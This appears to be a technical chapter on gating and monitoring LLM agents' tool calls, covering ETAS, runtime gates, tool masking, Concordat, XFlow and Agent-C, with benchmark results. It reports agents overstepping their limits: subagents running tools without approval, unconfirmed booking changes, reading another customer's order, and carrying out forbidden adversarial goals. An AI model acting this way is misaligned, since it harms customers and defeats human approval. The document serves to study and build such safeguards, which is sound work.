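P = 1 ⊔ a ; (a ⊔ w)*
```

The program obeys the rule if every sequence in *A*, and every beginning of such a sequence, is also in *P*. To test this, the compiler turns *P* into a finite-state machine and computes which states the sequences in *A* can lead to. There are three possible outcomes:

| Program | Summary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, then may write | a ; (1 ⊔ w) | every sequence is legal: proved |
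| Writes, then asks | w ; a | every sequence is illegal: rejected |
| Order depends on a branch | (a ; w) ⊔ (w ; a) | some are legal: accepted, with a monitor that checks at run time |

NIL's compiler would have rejected the last program. ETAS accepts it and stops it only if a run takes the illegal branch. ETAS therefore rejects fewer correct programs, but a developer who wants certainty before the run has to check whether the compiler left a monitor in the program.

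The summary also covers code in other functions and other agents. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about Goose, an agent for programmers, in which the main agent needed approval to run sensitive tools, but an agent it had started ran them without approval. In ETAS, the second agent's requests would be part of the first agent's summary.

For a dry run, a developer can replace the operation that writes to the repository with a *handler*, a piece of code that intercepts the request and does nothing. Standard effect systems then drop the write from the function's type, since nothing reaches the repository. ETAS drops the write from the set ε but keeps it in the summary *A*. A workflow that writes without approval therefore fails the check during a dry run, before anyone connects it to a real repository.

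Tan and colleagues prove that the requests in any run obey the rule, whether the compiler proved this in advance or kept a runtime monitor. The proof assumes that every external operation goes through the typed requests. It covers requests but not replies, so the rule `Approval.request >> Repo.apply` is satisfied even if the human says no and the program writes anyway. The workflow therefore needs an `if` to test the reply, and the system that carries out the write has to check permissions separately. The rule also allows any number of writes after a single approval.

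ETAS cannot express completion rules, because its rules can express only safety properties. A rule that allows a sequence must also allow every beginning of it, so a program that stops after `begin, update` does not break any rule.

The evaluation of these checks is small. The compiler accepted two correct test programs and rejected four altered ones, whose errors were operations in the wrong order, a forbidden write hidden by a handler, and operations outside the declared set. Tan and colleagues also ran ten scenarios on part of a coding agent written in ETAS, with handlers supplying the model's replies. Four ran to the end and six stopped where they should. No real model chose a call in these tests, so they show that the checker behaves as designed on known cases. The rest of the evaluation mostly measures speed and cost, including a 67.8% cut in input tokens from leaving unneeded material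 out of prompts.

In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote the code of two question-answering agents, and the compiler checked each version against fixed types and rules before it could run. Over five rounds, accuracy on financial questions rose from 69.9% to 78.9%. The checker fits this use best because the model's edits exist as text between runs, so all three premises can hold.

When a model picks calls one at a time, an ETAS compiler can still prove rules that depend only on which tools the model has. The reviewing agent can only read source files, so it can't break a rule against writing. But if an agent can call both `authenticate` and `query` at any time, its summary must be (authenticate ⊔ query)*, which includes sequences that begin with a query. The compiler can't prove that the login comes first, so it keeps the monitor.

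## Refusing calls at the interface

When a model chooses one call at a time, a developer can state the rules about call order in the prompt or enforce them with a gate. Rules in a prompt may get lost among other instructions. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) notes that a capable model will mostly follow a three-step recipe, but that a realistic set of instructions can contain more than twenty rules, on matters such as file names and the order of writes, which the model has to satisfy all at once. A gate is an ordinary program, so a developer can prove before any run that it will never let an out-of-order call through.

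### The gate, step by step

The gate needs the protocol's table, a variable for the current state, and a function that the scaffold runs for every tool call the model proposes:

```python
state = protocol.start
trace = []

def handle(call):
    global state
    legal = protocol.allowed(state)
    if call.name not in legal:
        return refusal(call, legal)      # no tool runs
    result = tools.run(call)
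    state = protocol.next(state, call, result)
    trace.append((call, result))
    return result
```

The function reads the state and looks up the legal calls. It refuses any other call and returns an error that lists the legal ones. If the call is legal, it runs the tool and uses the result to pick the next state. The scaffold sends the model whatever `handle` returns.

Here is the gate at work on the customer-records service:

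| The model proposes | State before | What the gate does | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| query | unauthenticated | refuses | unauthenticated |
| authenticate | unauthenticated | runs it; credentials refused | unauthenticated |
| query | unauthenticated | refuses | unauthenticated |
| authenticate | unauthenticated | runs it; credentials accepted | authenticated |
| query | authenticated | runs it | authenticated |

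The model proposed five calls, and the trace contains only the three legal ones.

### Why no illegal call gets through

Let the trace be (*a*₁, *r*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *r*ₙ), where each *a* is a call and each *r* is its result. It is legal if, starting from *s*₀, the protocol has an entry for every call in turn:

```
aᵢ ∈ allowed(sᵢ₋₁)   and   sᵢ = next(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, rᵢ)     for i = 1, …, n
```

After any number of proposed calls, the trace is legal and the variable `state` holds *s*ₙ, the state in which the trace ends. The proof is by induction on the number of proposals.

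- Before the first proposal, the trace is empty, which makes it legal, and `state` is *s*₀.
- Suppose the claim holds after *k* proposals and the model proposes another call. If the call is not in `allowed(state)`, then `handle` returns an error and changes neither the trace nor the state, so the claim still holds. If the call is in `allowed(state)`, the tool runs. The old trace was legal and ended in `state`, where the protocol has an entry for this call, so the longer trace is legal too. `handle` then moves `state` to the state in which the longer trace ends.

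The claim therefore holds after *k* + 1 proposals and, by induction, after any number. The model's only role in this argument is to propose calls, so the result holds for every model.

This gate refuses only illegal calls, so it never refuses a call from an agent that follows the protocol. The claim alone does not guarantee this, because a gate that refused every call would also satisfy it. The proof does not cover completion rules.

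The proof makes five assumptions about the software around the model:

1. Every tool call goes through `handle`.
2. `handle` finishes one call before it starts the next.
3. The recorded state matches the real state of the tools, at the start and after every call.
4. Each tool does only what its row in the table describes.
5. The table expresses the rule that the developer meant.

Some of these fail easily in practice. If a database library commits after every change, an `update` is also a `commit`, and the table is wrong about what the tool does. The model may also now have a way around `handle` besides shell tools and tools that run on the provider's machines. Under OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model can write a JavaScript program that calls any tool whose `allowed_callers` setting includes programs. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* describes a similar feature for Claude, in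 which one script can replace five separate exchanges between model and scaffold. The gate then has to check each call as the script makes it, since approving the script as a whole is not enough. Alternatively, the developer can prevent scripts from calling tools that have an order rule.

### Refusing, withholding and masking

The gate above acts after the model has proposed a call. A developer can also act earlier, by withholding tools or by masking them.

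The scaffold withholds a tool by leaving its definition out of the list it sends with the next request. In the *idle* state of the transaction protocol, the model would receive only the definition of `begin`.

Masking acts while the model is writing. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token *t* a probability *p*(*t*). If *L* is the set of tokens that can still lead to a legal call, a mask replaces these probabilities with

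```
p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all u in L)     if t is in L
p′(t) = 0                                        otherwise
```

The model can then still read the definition of `update` in the *idle* state, but it can't write the name in a tool call.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how the general-purpose agent Manus restricted which tools its model could call. A state machine decided which groups of tools were available, and the tools in each group shared a name prefix, such as `browser_` or `shell_`. To restrict the model to the browser, the scaffold wrote the start of the reply, up to and including `browser_`, and let the model continue. This needed no change to the tool definitions and no mask that tracked state during generation.

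The three methods differ in what they cost and in what the model learns:

| | Refuse | Withhold | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | after the reply | before the request | during the reply |
| An illegal attempt costs | one turn | usually nothing | nothing |
| Tool list | stays the same | changes with the state | stays the same |
| The model can read the tool's definition | yes | no | yes |
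| The model receives a reason | yes, in the error | only if the scaffold adds one | only if the scaffold adds one |
| Required from the provider | nothing | nothing, in the simplest form | a setting for it, or control over generation |

The proof can rely only on refusal, because a model can still name a withheld tool that was on its list three turns ago, and when a provider applies a mask, the developer has to trust the provider's software. A scaffold that withholds or masks tools can also keep the gate with little overhead, and the gate will then have to refuse fewer calls.

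### Wasted turns and lost caches

A refusal uses up a turn, because the scaffold has to send the conversation back to the model for another try. Turns lost like this are common even without rules about call order. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to calls to an editing tool, although older Claude models did not. The edits were usually right, but the tool rejected the calls and asked the model to try again.

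The wasted turn has some value, because the error stays in the conversation. Ji recommends leaving failed calls there because, in the Manus team's experience, a model is less likely to repeat an error that remains in its context. Masking leaves no such record, so the model may favor the same blocked tool at every turn, with the mask forcing a less probable call each time.

Withholding a tool avoids the wasted turn but can cost much more, because it can invalidate the prompt cache. A provider that has already processed the beginning of a request can store the work and charge less when the next request begins the same way. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, Claude's cache reads the tool definitions first, then the system prompt, then the messages. A change at one point invalidates everything after it, so editing a tool definition makes the provider process the whole conversation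 again.

Agents are unusually sensitive to this. According to Ji, a typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls, and the model read about 100 tokens for every token it wrote. In 2025, reading cached text with Claude Sonnet cost a tenth of the normal price. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) put the cost at a twentieth with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth with Claude Fable 5.1.

Suppose an agent on Claude Fable 5.1 has a conversation of 50,000 tokens, all of it cached:

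| Event | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the cached conversation once | 50,000 × $0.25 per million | 1.25 cents |
| Writing a refused call of 200 tokens | 200 × $50 per million | 1 cent |
| Reading and caching the conversation again after a tool change | 50,000 × $12.50 per million | 62.5 cents |

The last price includes the 25% surcharge that Anthropic adds for writing to the cache. A refusal costs a little over 2 cents here, so editing the tool list once costs about as much as 27 refusals. In a short conversation, editing the list can be cheaper than refusing calls, since a shorter tool list means less text to process on every turn.

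Editing the tool list can also make a request fail on recent Claude models. Claude returns a record of its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the scaffold sends back with the conversation so that the model can build on them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company now checks whether the tools, system prompt and messages before such a block are the same as when the model produced it, and returns an error if they differ. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

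Anthropic introduced the check because people had edited conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which they used to train other models. Scaffolds that withhold tools make the same kind of edit for a harmless purpose. A developer can have the provider drop the affected blocks, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning and may write many more tokens.

### What current model interfaces allow

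In July 2026, Anthropic released a test version of a feature that lets developers add or remove tools between turns for several Claude models, without editing the tool list or losing the cache. According to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, the scaffold does this by appending a system message that contains a `tool_addition` or `tool_removal` block. This message must come directly after a user message or the result of a tool that the provider ran. The scaffold sends its own tool results in user messages, so it can tell the model which tools are available as soon as the gate has updated its state. Since September, the appended message can also contain a tool's full definition, so the model need not see `commit` until the first time it is legal.

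The model can still read a removed tool's definition earlier in the conversation, which is another reason to keep the gate.

OpenAI's interface can restrict calls directly through `allowed_tools`, a setting that limits the model to a subset of the tools on its list. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends the setting because the list stays the same from one request to the next, which saves money through caching. For an agent in the *active* state, the scaffold would still send all four transaction tools but allow only `update`, `commit` and `rollback`.

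Claude has no equivalent. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists four settings for tool choice: the model decides, it must use some tool, it must use one particular tool, or it must not use any. The newest models reject the two settings that force a call. Changing the setting during a conversation also discards the cached messages, though not the cached tool definitions. Manus's method, in which the scaffold writes the start of the reply, no longer works with every Claude model, because Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject such requests.

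Developers who run an open model on their own machines control generation, so they can mask whatever they like. Some of the server software for running these models has a built-in setting for this. One such server is mistralrs, whose example program *Restrict tool choice to an allowed subset* uses Qwen3-4B.

A simpler measure works with every provider. The scaffold can list the legal calls for the model and let the gate refuse any others. It can put the list at the end of each tool result. With Claude, it can also use a system message, which has more authority than text from a user. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* mentions a change in the available tools as one use for such messages. It advises developers to state what has changed, since Claude resists system messages that appear to work against the user.

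Sometimes a developer can remove the order rule. In its guide, OpenAI recommends merging functions that the model always calls in sequence. If an agent must always fetch a plan's details before enrolling a customer, one tool can do both in the right order. OpenAI also advises against asking the model for arguments that the program already has. If the scaffold holds the current transaction's identifier, it can fill that in, so the model cannot supply an old one.

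### Tools that disappear

Withholding a tool can cause errors when the conversation still contains earlier calls to it. Ji reports that models in this situation often made malformed calls or called tools that didn't exist, unless a mask prevented them. Manus therefore avoided adding or removing tools during a task.

Sikaroudi ran into a related problem in the first live test of Concordat. The model stopped relying on an earlier result because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the tool list. Sikaroudi fixed this by explaining in the system prompt that the agent will receive its tools step by step, and by ending each tool result with the actions that are now legal.

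Hiding a tool can also mislead a model about what is possible. An agent that has never seen a refund tool has little reason to ask the customer the question that would unlock it, and it may tell the customer that it can't give refunds. So the prompt has to mention the hidden tools and the conditions that unlock them. The gate enforces those conditions with or without this text, but the agent may need it to complete its task.

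### Several calls in one reply

Models often put more than one call in a reply, and Claude does so by default when a request would benefit from it. This threatens the assumption that the gate finishes one call before it starts the next. Suppose a transaction is *active* and a reply contains these two calls:

```
commit
update
```

Both calls are legal in *active*, so a gate that checks them together before running either accepts both. The `update` then reaches a transaction that has ended. If the scaffold runs the calls at the same time, the outcome depends on which one reaches the database first.

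The remedy is to pass the calls to `handle` one by one, in the order the model wrote them. The `commit` runs, the state changes to *ended*, and the gate refuses the `update`. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* leaves the order of execution to the developer and suggests running calls in sequence if they have side effects or depend on one another. The scaffold must still return a result for every call in the reply. For a call it didn't run, the result is an error with a short explanation.

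Handling calls in sequence can save turns. A model may send `authenticate` and `query` in the same reply. The gate lets the query through if the service accepts the credentials and refuses it otherwise. Under withholding, the model could not have sent both calls together, because `query` would not have been on its tool list yet.

Withholding has a gap here too, because the scaffold chooses the list of tools only once per reply. A model with `commit` and `update` on its list can call them in the wrong order within one reply, so the scaffold has to keep the gate or allow only one call per reply. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have a setting for this limit. With Claude, the developer should choose it at the start, because changing it later discards the cached messages. The limit slows an agent down on work such as reading ten files, which it could otherwise request together.

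### How Concordat works

Concordat, the Python library from which the definition of a protocol as (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*) came, combines withholding with refusal. It checks a protocol when the developer defines it and rejects any that fails one of five conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| There is a final state | *F* ≠ ∅ | a process that has no defined end |
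| Final states allow no calls | allowed(*s*) = ∅ for *s* in *F* | more work after the outcome |
| Every call leads somewhere | *δ*(*s*, *a*) ≠ ∅ wherever it is defined | a call with no next state |
| Every state is reachable | some path leads from *s*₀ to *s* | a misspelled or forgotten state |
| There are no dead ends | some path leads from *s* into *F* | a state in which the agent is stuck |

If a protocol fails, the error message lists the states at fault. The file and transaction protocols, like the customer-records service, fail the condition on final states because an agent may end its run in *unopened* or *idle* but may also make a call from either state. For the transaction protocol, a developer could make *ended* the only final state.

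Developers don't write the tuple themselves. They write a Python class whose methods are the tools, and they mark each method with a decorator, a line above the method that attaches information to it. This class joins the login and the transaction and adds a human decision:

```python
class RecordEditor(Agent):
    final = {"ended"}
    budget = Budget(tokens=50_000, tool_calls=20)

    @tool(when="start", then={True: "idle", False: "start"})
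    def authenticate(self, password: str) -> bool: ...

    @tool(when="idle", then="active")
    def begin(self) -> str: ...

    @tool(when="active", then="active")
    def update(self, customer_id: int, email: str) -> str: ...

    @tool(when="active", then="ended")
    def rollback(self) -> str: ...

    @human(when="active", approve="approved", reject="active")
    def request_commit(self) -> str:
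        return f"Make these changes permanent? {self.changes}"

    @tool(when="approved", then="ended")
    def commit(self) -> str: ...
```

In each decorator, `when` gives the state in which the call is legal, and `then` gives the next state. For `authenticate`, the next state depends on the returned value, as in Mungo. Concordat builds the protocol from these decorators and can draw it as a diagram, so someone who doesn't read code can review it. It also rejects a subclass that could bypass its parent's protocol.

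The `@human` decorator marks a step that the model can request but not decide. Concordat passes the method's return text to an approver, a function that the application supplies and that returns either approve or reject. Here the text comes from a list of changes that `update` would keep in `self.changes`, so the person doesn't have to rely on the model's summary. After approval only `commit` is legal, so the model can't add another change before the commit.

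On every turn, Concordat

1. computes the legal calls for the current state;
2. sends the model only those tools, with parallel calls turned off;
3. returns an error if the model calls something else or supplies invalid arguments, before any code in the tool runs;
4. runs a legal call, moves to the next state, and adds the newly legal actions to the result.

It also subtracts the tokens and tool calls from the agent's budget. An agent that hands work to another agent gives up part of its budget, so the two can't both use the same tokens. This is how a linear value works, except that Concordat checks it at run time. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount, which a later release fixed.

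The whole library is about 850 lines long.

### Airline customers who refuse to say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The protocol had two states, *chatting* and *confirmed*. Lookup tools were legal in both states, but tools that change the database were legal only in *confirmed*. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" set the state to *confirmed*, and any other customer message set it to *chatting*. The model therefore could not make the database-changing tools legal through its own calls.

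The benchmark's simulated customers normally agree at once. With these customers, neither the standard agent nor the Concordat agent broke the rule, and each completed 44 of the 50 tasks on Claude Haiku 5.5. A partial run with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 also had no violations.

Sikaroudi then added an instruction for every customer to push back without saying yes the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, for example with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." If the agent asked again, the customer would agree, so an agent could complete every task within the rules by asking twice.

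| Model | Agent | Tasks completed | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Unconfirmed changes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 | 26 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three passes through the tasks, excluding some runs that Sikaroudi lost to a usage limit. The standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13, 9 and 7 tasks on the three passes. Eight of the 13 cases on the first pass were near misses, in which the agent still earned full reward because the database ended up as the benchmark expected.

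Others did real damage. In one gpt-4.1 run, a customer wanted cheaper seats for a family and pushed back when the agent asked for confirmation. The standard agent booked an extra trip that nobody had requested, later also changed the original booking, and failed the task. The Concordat agent said it needed a clear yes, described the change again, and made only the correct change after the customer agreed.

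Withholding tools accounted for nearly all of the effect. On the first Haiku pass, the model tried only once to call a writing tool before the customer had agreed, and the gate refused the call.

The zeros in the table were certain in advance, because the gate and the count of violations use the same test for a yes, so the gate can't let through a change that the count would flag. The experiment measures how often the standard agent breaks the rule and how large the gate's drawbacks are. The measured rate of violations looks sound. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the flagged changes, and in all but two the customer had plainly not agreed. In the other two the customer had said "go ahead", which the policy arguably doesn't accept.

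The effect on task completion is less clear. With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed seven fewer tasks than the standard agent, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.17). In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent completed, the Concordat agent couldn't make the change because the customer repeatedly refused to confirm it, and it transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the agent's instructions, saying that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason for a transfer, and that the agent should restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1 and the new instructions, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent 11, and the Concordat agent completed slightly more tasks. Since the model and the instructions changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

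Costs were small, and neither agent was consistently cheaper. On the first Haiku pass with difficult customers, the Concordat agent cost $1.64 and the standard agent cost $1.76, probably because the Concordat agent's tool lists were shorter. With gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent cost more, $3.47 compared with $3.13, because its conversations were longer.

The evidence comes from one kind of business, two models and few trials, and gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025. The keyword test is crude enough to accept "yes, but not that one", and Sikaroudi recommends a button for real use. A single yes also unlocks every write tool until the customer's next message, so an agent could describe one change, get a yes, and make a different one without the gate or the count detecting it.

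*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) controls more of the workflow. A developer uses the system's own language to write a readable document with blocks of code for the stages of the work, the values that agents share and the conditions for moving on. A compiler checks that every name and transition exists, and the runtime then blocks sensitive tools until the required event has happened. Li and colleagues tested the system on τ³-bench and counted a run as compliant if it obeyed the rules in the benchmark's written policy. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the telecom tasks, compliance rose from 63.7% to 100%, while task success stayed near 100%. Across the six combinations of model and domain, success fell by about two percentage points in two, and compliance stayed below 100% in three, including 82.5% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, so these gates did not enforce the whole policy.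 One pair of runs also shows why a keyword is a poor test of consent. A customer wanted to correct a passenger's name, and the agent asked whether the date of birth was still right. The customer said yes and asked for the name to be updated. The agent without XFlow made the change at once, which Concordat's gate would have allowed, but Li and colleagues counted it as a violation because the customer had confirmed only the date of birth.

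## Rules that depend on which user, file or transaction

Suppose an agent in an online shop authenticates Ana and then queries one of Ben's orders. The customer-records protocol has a single current state, which became *authenticated* when the service accepted Ana's credentials. A gate that follows this protocol allows the query, so Ana can read Ben's order.

Kamath and colleagues recorded a similar case in their simulated shop. A customer, Sophia Hernandez, wanted to return a laptop from an order belonging to another customer, Ethan Thomas. The agent ran on Qwen3-14B. AgentSpec, an earlier system for restricting tool calls, enforced the shop's rules. The agent correctly confirmed Sophia's identity and then tried to fetch Ethan's order.

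### One state machine for each identifier

A parametric protocol keeps a separate copy of the state machine for each user, file or transaction. Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, give a general way to do this. Each call carries a binding that names what the call concerns, such as ⟨user = Ana⟩. For a binding θ, the slice of a trace keeps the calls whose bindings are part of θ and drops the rest. If τ is a trace and *a* is a call with binding β, then

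```
(empty trace)↓θ = empty trace
(τ · a⟨β⟩)↓θ    = (τ↓θ) · a     if β is part of θ
                = τ↓θ           otherwise
```

*A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) defines a whole trace as legal if the ordinary state machine accepts the slice for every binding that arises from the trace. In the opening example, Ben's slice is a single `query`, which the protocol forbids in its starting state.

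Here are five calls to a service that has logins and transactions, with the state of each machine after the call. A transaction gets its identifier from the result of `begin`.

| Call | Ana | Ben | tx_1 | tx_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| authenticate Ana (accepted) | authenticated | unauthenticated | idle | idle |
| begin, which returns tx_1 | authenticated | unauthenticated | active | idle |
| authenticate Ben (refused) | authenticated | unauthenticated | active | idle |
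| begin, which returns tx_2 | authenticated | unauthenticated | active | active |
| commit tx_1 | authenticated | unauthenticated | ended | active |

The gate would now allow a query about Ana or an update in `tx_2`, but refuse a query about Ben or an update in `tx_1`.

A binding can also include two things. Suppose an agent may send a file to a user only if that user has requested it and the file is still open. This rule needs a separate state machine for each pair of user and file. A `close` call specifies only the file, so it belongs to the slice of every pair that includes that file and can change the state of many machines.

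### Why one finite machine is not enough

With *n* users there are 2ⁿ possible sets of logged-in users. A single machine with 1,000 states can't keep track of ten users, because there are 1,024 possible sets and at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. Some user is logged in under one of those sets but not the other, and the machine gives the same answer to a query about that user in both cases, so one answer is wrong. Adding states only raises the number of users at which the machine fails.

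A gate avoids this by storing a table of identifiers instead of a single state:

```python
states = {}     # identifier -> current state

def is_legal(call):
    current = states.get(identifier(call), protocol.start)
    return call.name in protocol.allowed(current)
```

The gate treats any identifier missing from the table as being in the starting state. After running a legal call, the gate writes the new state into the table. A trace is finite, so the table is too, and each check still takes one lookup.

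The table can grow for as long as the agent runs. For ordinary programs, *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* considers how a monitor can save work by using information about objects the program has finished with. An agent's identifiers, however, are text, and the model can write an old one again at any time, so whether the gate can safely delete an entry depends on the protocol. It can delete the entry for an ended transaction, because it would then treat the transaction as *idle* and still refuse any update or commit. If it deleted the entry for a closed file, it would treat the file as *unopened* and the agent could open it again.

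Slicing also can't express every rule about identifiers. Suppose a service keeps only one customer logged in, so that Ben's login ends Ana's. Ana's slice doesn't contain Ben's login, so her machine stays in *authenticated*. *Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (Grigore, Distefano and colleagues, 2012) addresses such rules with a finite-state machine that has a fixed number of registers, each holding one value from the trace. This example needs one register, which every accepted login overwrites. The machine allows a query only about the customer whose name is in the register.

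Developers who need more freedom can write rules in first-order temporal logic, which adds phrases such as "for every customer" and "there is an order" to statements about the sequence of events. Kekatos and colleagues used a version with time limits for the attack logs. However, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, proved that no complete monitor can exist for their version of the logic, because monitoring it amounts to an undecidable problem. They also found rules for which any monitor's memory must grow with the trace.

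A program can check a rule that mentions only earlier calls by searching a finite trace. Deciding whether any future sequence of calls could still satisfy all the rules is much harder.

### The rules in Agent-C

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, puts this harder question to a solver before each tool call. Its rules combine a few predicates with "and", "or" and "not". Three of them describe the order of two calls. Here P and Q are tools, and φ₁ and φ₂ are conditions on the data:

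```
Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂):
    for every call t to P that satisfies φ₁,
    there is a call t′ < t to Q that satisfies φ₂

After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂):
    for every call t to P that satisfies φ₁,
    there is a call t′ > t to Q that satisfies φ₂

Seq(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂):
    there are calls t < t′, where t is a call to P that satisfies φ₁
    and t′ is a call to Q that satisfies φ₂
```

The condition φ₂ can compare the two calls. An agent that never calls P satisfies `Before`, but `Seq` requires both calls to happen. Negating `Seq` bans a sequence. The predicates `Forall` and `Exists` concern calls to one tool.

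The rule that an agent must open a file before reading it is

```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

"For every call" covers all files, so the developer doesn't need to set up a machine for each one. But `Before` ignores what happens between the two calls, so this rule also accepts `open, close, read`. Adding "not `Seq`" for `close` and `read` on the same file fixes this for the file protocol in this reference, where *closed* is final. It wouldn't work for files that an agent may reopen, because it would ban every read after the first `close`. Predicates can't be nested in this language, so a rule can't directly require that no `close` came after the latest `open`.

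The shop's rule on order details, without a check that the order exists, is

```
Before(get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
       f: find_user_id_by_email(email = .*),
       output(f) != "Error: user not found"  and
       state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f))
```

Suppose the agent has looked up Ana and proposes to fetch Ben's order. The call contains an order number but no customer, so the trace alone can't show whose order it is. Agent-C runs `order_belongs_to`, a read-only function supplied by the tool's developer, and gets Ben's identifier. No earlier lookup returned that identifier, so Agent-C rejects the call. This check depends on no other process changing the tools' state.

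State queries can also enforce rules that don't concern the sequence of calls. The refund rule allows a payment method if `payment_method_same` finds it on the original order or if its identifier contains the text `gift_card`. The gift card check is looser than the shop's written policy, which requires the gift card to be in the customer's account already.

Agent-C can't express the completion rule for transactions as directly as it can for files, because `After` can compare only the arguments of calls, and a transaction's identifier is a result of `begin`. The developer could attach the rule to `update`, which takes the identifier as an argument. But each transaction may end in either a commit or a rollback, and combining two `After` rules with "or" would require the agent to commit every transaction or roll back every transaction. A run that commits one and rolls back another would break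 the rule. A single tool that ends a transaction either way would solve this second problem.

### What the solver decides

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and asks Z3, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, about

```
(the trace begins with these calls)  and  (the rules hold)
```

The formula has a solution if some continuation of the trace obeys every rule. Requiring all continuations to obey the rules would be too strict, since an agent could nearly always break a rule later. If the agent reads a file it never opened, no continuation can make the trace valid, so Z3 finds no solution. If the agent opens a file, a later `close` can still satisfy `After`, so Agent-C allows the call.

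Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds a solution. If Z3 reaches its two-minute limit without a result, Agent-C rejects the call. A formula that is too hard to solve in time can therefore block a legal call but can't let an illegal one through.

What happens after a rejection depends on the model. With an open model, Agent-C controls generation and can backtrack:

1. The model writes a tool name, then the arguments one at a time.
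2. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model writes it again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C runs the state queries and Z3 checks the formula.
4. If the check fails, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool name and the model tries again.

Providers of closed models don't reveal the probability of every possible next token, so Agent-C can't do this with them. Instead, it checks each complete call and prompts the model again if it rejects the call. With both open and closed models, Agent-C gives up after a fixed number of attempts and uses a tool whose only function is to add an error message to the conversation.

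If the model writes a message to the user instead of a call, Agent-C checks whether the run may end there. It adds an event called `End_safe`, after which no more calls can occur, and runs Z3 on the formula again. If Z3 finds a solution, the run ends with `End_safe`. Otherwise it ends with `End_error`, which signals that a required call may be missing.

The soundness theorem concerns single steps. Let τ ⊢ Ψ mean that some continuation of the trace τ satisfies the rules Ψ. Then

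```
if τ ⊢ Ψ and Agent-C returns the call a, then (τ followed by a) ⊢ Ψ
```

Kamath and colleagues prove by induction that every run that ends with `End_safe` obeys all the rules. The algorithm returns a call only after Z3 has found a solution. Adding the tool's result to the trace can't make the trace illegal, because no rule may refer to the result of the current call or a future one.

### What "some continuation exists" leaves open

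The continuation that Z3 found may never happen, as with Concordat's check for dead ends. If it doesn't, the run ends with `End_error`, possibly with a file still open.

The continuation may also be impossible in practice. Suppose an agent must close every support ticket it opens, but may close a ticket only after a manager's approval tool has returned "yes". When the agent opens a ticket, the formula has a solution in which the manager later says yes, because the formula leaves the results of future calls open. If the manager instead says no, the agent can't close the ticket without breaking the approval rule, even though Agent-C was correct under its definition to allow each call.

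### How Agent-C performed

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C in late 2025 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each area, in which the user wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another customer's order. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard (which uses a second language model to judge each call), and an unrestricted agent. The table gives the shop results as percentages. "Completed" means the agent finished the task without breaking the policy, and "harm" means it carried out the forbidden goal.

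| Model | Safeguard | Obeyed policy | Completed | Obeyed policy, adversarial | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
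| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 3.9 |

Agent-C also scored 100% for obeying the policy on the airline tasks, where the unrestricted closed models scored about 70%. It raised task completion from 42.0% to 43.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 38.0% to 42.8% with GPT-5. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed 38.7% of the airline tasks and Agent-C completed 35.8%.

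The gains in completion partly reflect how Kamath and colleagues scored the runs. A run that breaks the policy never counts as completed, so the unrestricted Qwen3-32B couldn't have scored above 37.7% for completion in the shop, however many tasks it finished. The scores for obeying the policy are also weak evidence of consent. The rules required the agent to call a tool named `action_confirmed`, which recorded that the customer had confirmed a change, before making that change. The rules can't detect a model that calls the tool without asking the customer.

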